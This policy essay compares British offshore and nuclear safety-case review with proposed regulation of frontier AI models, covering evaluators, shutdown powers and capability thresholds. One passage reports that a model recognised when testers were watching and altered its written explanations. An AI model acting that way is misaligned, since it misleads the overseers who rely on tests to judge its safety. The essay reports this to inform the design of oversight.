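If a government required AI developers to write safety cases, it would also need people to read them and a procedure for deciding whether to accept them. In Britain, HSE's published assessment principles for offshore safety cases and ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles* for nuclear sites describe what inspectors should look for, so an operator can find out in advance how the regulator will judge its case.

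### From first talks to inspection

Regulators start discussing a project with its operator or designer before there is a safety case to review. An operator planning a new production platform must send the regulator its design early enough to take account of any comments the regulator makes within three months. At that stage, moving the crew's quarters only requires changing a drawing. For a new type of reactor, ONR and the designer first agree which parts of the design ONR will assess and when the documents will arrive, which ONR expects to take about a year.

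The operator of a new platform must submit its safety case at least six months before operations start. Officials check that it contains everything the regulations require, such as a description of the management system and the plan for evacuating the crew. Specialists then challenge the claims and the evidence. A fire engineer might ask why the operator expects a wall to withstand a fire for an hour, and an expert on human error might ask whether a tired night shift could carry out a 20-step procedure.

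ONR grades its challenges to reactor designers by seriousness. A regulatory query is a request for information. A regulatory observation identifies a possible shortfall, and the designer has to produce a plan for resolving it. A regulatory issue is a shortfall serious enough to prevent acceptance. Inspectors sample the documents, concentrating on topics where an error would do most harm, and look further if the samples are poor. ONR also expects a safety case to identify its areas of optimism and uncertainty as well as its strengths, so a case that identifies no weaknesses falls short regardless of its evidence.

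Reviewers can test some claims themselves. ONR hires outside engineers to repeat parts of a designer's analysis. Offshore operators must have an independent and competent person check safety-critical equipment, though the operators choose that person.

The decision often falls somewhere between yes and no. In December 2011 ONR gave interim acceptance to two reactor designs. The EPR, submitted by the French companies EDF and Areva, had 31 issues outstanding, and Westinghouse's AP1000 had 51. EDF and Areva resolved theirs within a year. Westinghouse suspended the work for several years and received final acceptance only in March 2017. If an applicant cannot answer the regulator's questions, the regulator may keep asking them and never formally refuse the case.

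When HSE accepts an offshore case, it concludes that the operator's arrangements would meet the legal requirements if the operator kept to them. Inspectors then have to check whether the operator does. HSE visited nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007 and found that the upkeep of safety-critical equipment varied widely, although every installation needed an accepted safety case to operate. Operators must review their cases thoroughly at least every five years, and submit a revised case three months before they make a material change.

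The nuclear procedure takes much longer than the offshore one. ONR assessed Hitachi-GE's ABWR reactor from 2013 to 2017 and the Chinese-designed HPR1000 from 2017 to 2022. ONR has more than 600 staff and charges the industry for most of its work.

### The record offshore

No fire or explosion on a British offshore installation since 1992 has killed people on the scale of Piper Alpha. The safety case regime may be the reason, but such disasters were also rare under the old rules. Piper Alpha exploded about 20 years after Britain began producing gas from the North Sea, so suppose the old rules would have led to one such disaster every 20 years on average. If the new regulations had not changed that rate, the chance of no such disaster in the 33 years since 1992 would be e^(−33/20), or about 19%.

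Smaller accidents are common enough to count, but the totals depend on what HSE includes. Its offshore injury statistics leave out helicopter flights, such as the one that crashed in April 2009, killing 16 people on their way back from a platform. An accepted case also does not prevent every accident on the platform. In 2003, escaping gas killed two men inside a leg of Shell's Brent Bravo.

Too much else changed around 1992 to isolate the effect of the regulations. HSE took over offshore safety from the Department of Energy in 1991, operators fitted emergency shutdown valves, and in 1996 new rules changed which injuries employers had to report. The regulations covered every British installation, so no comparable group of platforms operated without them. American waters had no such regime, but they are a weak comparison because the Gulf of Mexico differs from the North Sea in its weather,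 its wells and the age of its equipment. A single accident there, such as the 2010 explosion that killed 11 men on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, also proves little about the effect of the regulations.

The Health Foundation, a British charity, published a review of safety cases in six industries, *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* (2012), to see what hospitals could learn. It found that practitioners mostly valued safety cases, but there was little published evidence that they had made anything safer. The practitioners' opinion is some evidence, because they have seen safety cases expose real faults, as Wilkinson did with the missing shutdown valves, but people who write or assess safety cases for a living are not neutral.

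### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Escaping fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The Nimrod fleet's recent safety case had failed to recognise this danger.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He blamed all three organisations involved. BAE Systems, which wrote it, left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not tell its customer the scale of this at the handover. The project team at the Ministry of Defence left the task to a relatively junior person and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly. Many people assumed that the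 Nimrod aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry.

Anyone who counted the open entries in the hazard log would have had grounds to send the safety case back. The Nimrod example is therefore stronger evidence against leaving the review to the author's customer and a paid adviser than against safety cases themselves. But the safety case may also have done harm by letting people who might have worried about the hot pipe believe that somebody had already checked it.

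### Putting the opposite case

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed in 2024 that decision-makers read each safety case alongside a risk case, which argues that the system's risks are unacceptably high. They compared this to putting the AI system on trial and noted that the practice did not seem common in other industries.

In the hacking case that Barrett and colleagues examined, the developer has seven days to take its model offline after a new type of attack. An ordinary reviewer would check that the developer could meet that deadline, while someone writing a risk case would look for an attack that does its damage in two days. Writing a risk case is a much better way to find missing branches in an argument, and it reduces the effect of the developer's confirmation bias. But it needs a second expert team with enough access to the model to build a serious argument, and that team could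 become attached to its own conclusion.

Clymer and colleagues want a regulator to read a separate risk case, which argues the opposite conclusion, alongside the operator's safety case. Nobody has shown that a regulator decides more accurately after reading both. A regulator could test this cheaply by commissioning risk cases for a few models whose safety arguments it already has. In British defence, Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", partly to direct writers' attention to risk, and making them shorter and easier to read. The ministry kept the old name, which its 2024 guide still uses. That decision is little evidence against the AI proposal, because Haddon-Cave wanted to change the operator's own document rather than add a second one.

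### What carries over to frontier models

| | British nuclear and offshore regulation | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | More than 600 staff at ONR alone | A few small evaluators, mostly non-profit |
| Evidence | Drawings and calculations that outside engineers can repeat | Models, training data and logs that the developer controls |
| Time for review | At least six months for a platform, four or five years for a reactor design | Up to 30 days under a voluntary US scheme |
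| Pace of change | Decades of operation, with notice of material changes | About three months between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra |

The shortage of reviewers would be hard to fix quickly. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which reprints a CNBC article, names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among the few evaluators that AI companies have turned to. It is not settled who will fund them or how much access they will have. The US government has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a post by a former White House staffer, senior officials dismissed CAISI's new head within days of the appointment, and most of its other staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the spring's security crisis.

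A reactor designer also holds most of the evidence, but an engineer with the drawings can recalculate how hot the core gets. An AI evaluator needs the model itself, and often needs staff who can explain how a test went. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to working with such evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and such fear would limit what a reviewer can learn from staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

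A reviewer with access to the model can still misjudge a safety case. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, misaligned outcomes in one of OpenAI's safety tests fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and in tests of its ability to evade oversight it began to recognise when testers were watching and altered its explanations. A reviewer who saw only the fall in misaligned outcomes would think the case for Astra had become stronger.

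The six-month wait is the hardest part to transfer to AI. If OpenAI had submitted a case for GPT-5.6 six months before release, it would have had to start work on the case long before the final model existed. The model's successor would have been almost ready by the time the regulator decided. Hyperdimensional adds that developers recover a large part of a model's training cost in its first few months on the market, before competitors catch up. This makes each week of review expensive, so a regulator would come under pressure to skip steps.

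Two features of the offshore regime would shorten the wait. Early talks would let the regulator settle its main questions while the developer is still planning the training run. Under the rule on material changes, the regulator reviews only the change, not the whole platform again. An AI developer and the regulator could agree in advance how much further training or which new tools would require a fresh decision. They could start from Buhl and colleagues' margins for expected gains from better prompting, but the regulator would have to measure those gains itself or rely on the developer to report when they had used up the margin.

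### Deciding without a published standard

The United States had no such procedure in June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The order rules out a mandatory licence or preclearance, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, and asks two security agencies to develop classified benchmarks. The deadline for designing the voluntary scheme is 1 August (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The order included no specifics on safety testing (Insurance Journal, *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in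 New Order*, 2026).

Ten days later the government used a different legal route to restrict access to two models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*.

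The directive did not detail the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which limit its use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. The company described the problem as narrow. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

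On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In between, Anthropic worked on the safeguards. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* reports the company's claim that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new versions and found both "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see from outside why the government suspended the model. Officials may have had secret evidence, but no published reasons let anyone check. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

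The government thus refused before testing, and Anthropic had no agreed scope, no list of claims to prove and no stated criterion for getting its model back. An offshore operator whose case has failed at least knows which regulation it has not met.

Hyperdimensional reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. The author had argued that the voluntary order would become compulsory licensing in practice, and considered the two cases proof of this. But the directive against Anthropic rested on export controls, not the order, so the order may have mattered less than the government's willingness to use whatever powers it had.

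The same post predicts that the government will refuse every request for general release until there is a safety standard. That prediction was too strong, since Fable 5 came back within weeks, a month before the voluntary scheme was due. A government can approve a release without a published standard, but the next developer then doesn't learn what it has to show. The author also argues that developers need experience from large-scale use to improve their safeguards. Accepting a case with conditions would meet that need better than a full release or a ban, if the regulator stated the conditions and what would lift them.

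### Who could stop a model

Members of Congress have proposed clearer powers. In July, House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let officials order companies to shut down models that endanger lives or the economy. In September, a bipartisan group of senators discussed letting the government block unsafe models and letting companies challenge its decisions in court. According to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, the Senate proposal had not moved forward by late October.

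Anthropic circulated its own draft federal bill in September. It would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. Developers would also have to publish test findings and let independent evaluators review their models routinely, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

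California meanwhile asked for advice. Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* of 18 September 2026 led to submissions from Anthropic and OpenAI, which the Russian report *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* compares. The state's agencies delivered their recommendations on 16 November. The recommendations are not binding and need the legislature's approval, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

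| Proposal | Who checks the model | Who could stop it | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, September | Independent evaluators | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Anthropic to California, 15 October | Evaluators paid from a fund run by the state | A court, at the state attorney general's request | An independent review confirms a risk of catastrophic damage |
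| OpenAI to California, 20 October | Annual auditors, and separate technical reviewers when serious risks arise | The developer, which must build and use emergency shutdown mechanisms | A serious threat |
| California's agencies, 16 November | Licensed evaluators who report unredacted findings to the state | State officials, with court review afterwards | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |

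An offshore oil company may not start until the regulator has accepted its case, so the platform stays idle if nobody decides. Under all four proposals, however, a model stays in use unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, and a government that could not obtain the developer's evidence would be unable to stop its use. A court protects companies against a repeat of June, when officials gave no detailed reasons, but it needs evidence and time.

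The word "imminently" in Anthropic's draft could make the burden very heavy. A model that helps someone prepare a biological weapon over a year might not pose an imminent risk on any particular day. Nathan Calvin, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft set an "enormously high bar" for blocking a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by citing decisions that had hurt the company in some way, such as delaying Mythos and supporting California's S.B. 53. Those decisions are evidence of the company's intentions, but a court would have to apply the bill's wording.

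The draft would also override parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended this as a possible trade for a strong national standard and promised to revise the text so that states kept a role in shutdowns and in setting standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was not a strong standard. If Congress passed the bill before California legislated, much would depend on how a court read the clause overriding state law.

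The two companies also disagree about kill switches. Anthropic opposes compulsory kill switches for whole models and prefers measures that disable one agent or cut off one customer. OpenAI accepts compulsory mechanisms but says there is no universal button, because stopping a training run, isolating an agent and suspending a service are different operations. It also concedes that developers cannot always switch off copies of open-weight (downloadable) models. In practice, the companies differ less than their slogans suggest. The Californian agencies would also have officials use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed.

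OpenAI's distinction between audits and technical reviews is useful for anyone assessing a safety case. An auditor can establish that a company ran the tests it promised, but only a technical reviewer can judge whether those tests support the claim. The state laws in force mostly leave open whether they do. OpenAI would have audits every year but technical reviews only when serious risks arise in training, testing or internal use. Somebody has to decide when such risks have arisen, and the developer will usually know about them first.

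### Who pays and who writes the test

Evaluators depend on the companies they examine. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Anthropic's pooled fund would remove the direct payment, although a company could still hinder an evaluator by delaying access. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the Californian panel would license evaluators, revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise, and consider having officials assign them to companies. Assignment would do more for independence than pooled funding, because an evaluator could write a critical report without worrying about the next contract. QinetiQ's work on the Nimrod shows why the licence should also depend on competence and diligence.

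The panel also wants developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds proposals for a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors and for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The report covers only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or harm to children, so it would not lead to anything like an ethical assurance case. Its coauthors argue that evaluators trained on catastrophic risk will find it easier to test for other harms later. According to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*, Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report and that he would issue an order to speed up their implementation.

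*People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they cross each of a series of shared capability thresholds. This amounts to a safety case at each threshold. The first threshold would concern whether a developer can still reliably monitor its model. Without common rules, caution puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, and OpenAI cites its own pause in September as an example, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

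To place a model on the scale, OpenAI suggests perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th piece of a text with N pieces, then:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i) ]

If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 50% and 12.5%, the geometric mean is 25% and the perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

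Perplexity is hard to inflate by asking cleverer questions, and measuring it requires no judgement about what counts as dangerous. But regulators would have to keep the test text secret, since a model trained on it would score too well, and make sure that scores are comparable between models that divide text into different pieces. A model can also become much more dangerous without predicting text any better, for instance after reinforcement learning on hacking tasks or when a developer connects it to new tools. A perplexity threshold alone would miss both changes, so regulators would have to rely heavily on the other evaluations.

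The proposal leaves open who sets the thresholds and who decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. If companies write their own test, they have less need for regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted by Tom's Hardware, accepts that many of the companies' concerns are genuine but warns against letting them form "a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds the timing of the companies' calls for a slower pace suspicious, because cheaper Chinese models are undercutting them. A September report by Mozilla put the gap between leading closed American models and their open-weight competitors at just over four months.

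OpenAI's global affairs chief concedes part of this in *The AI policy window is open* (Lehane, 2026), where he writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and that democratically accountable standards should replace those rules. He wants the standards to cover only the handful of well-resourced laboratories at the frontier, which would spare start-ups the cost. This weakens the suspicion that the standards are meant to keep small competitors out, but the worry about how strict they will be remains, because the companies that would have to pass the test are also the main source of advice on its contents.

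Regulators need some of their advice from companies, which know their models best. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on S.B. 53, describes companies designing their own precautions and disclosing the evidence, while public bodies verify it. British offshore law gives the regulator, HSE, a larger role, because HSE also sets the principles for judging a case. A government could let OpenAI propose perplexity as a measure but still set the limit, choose the test text and appoint the testers itself.
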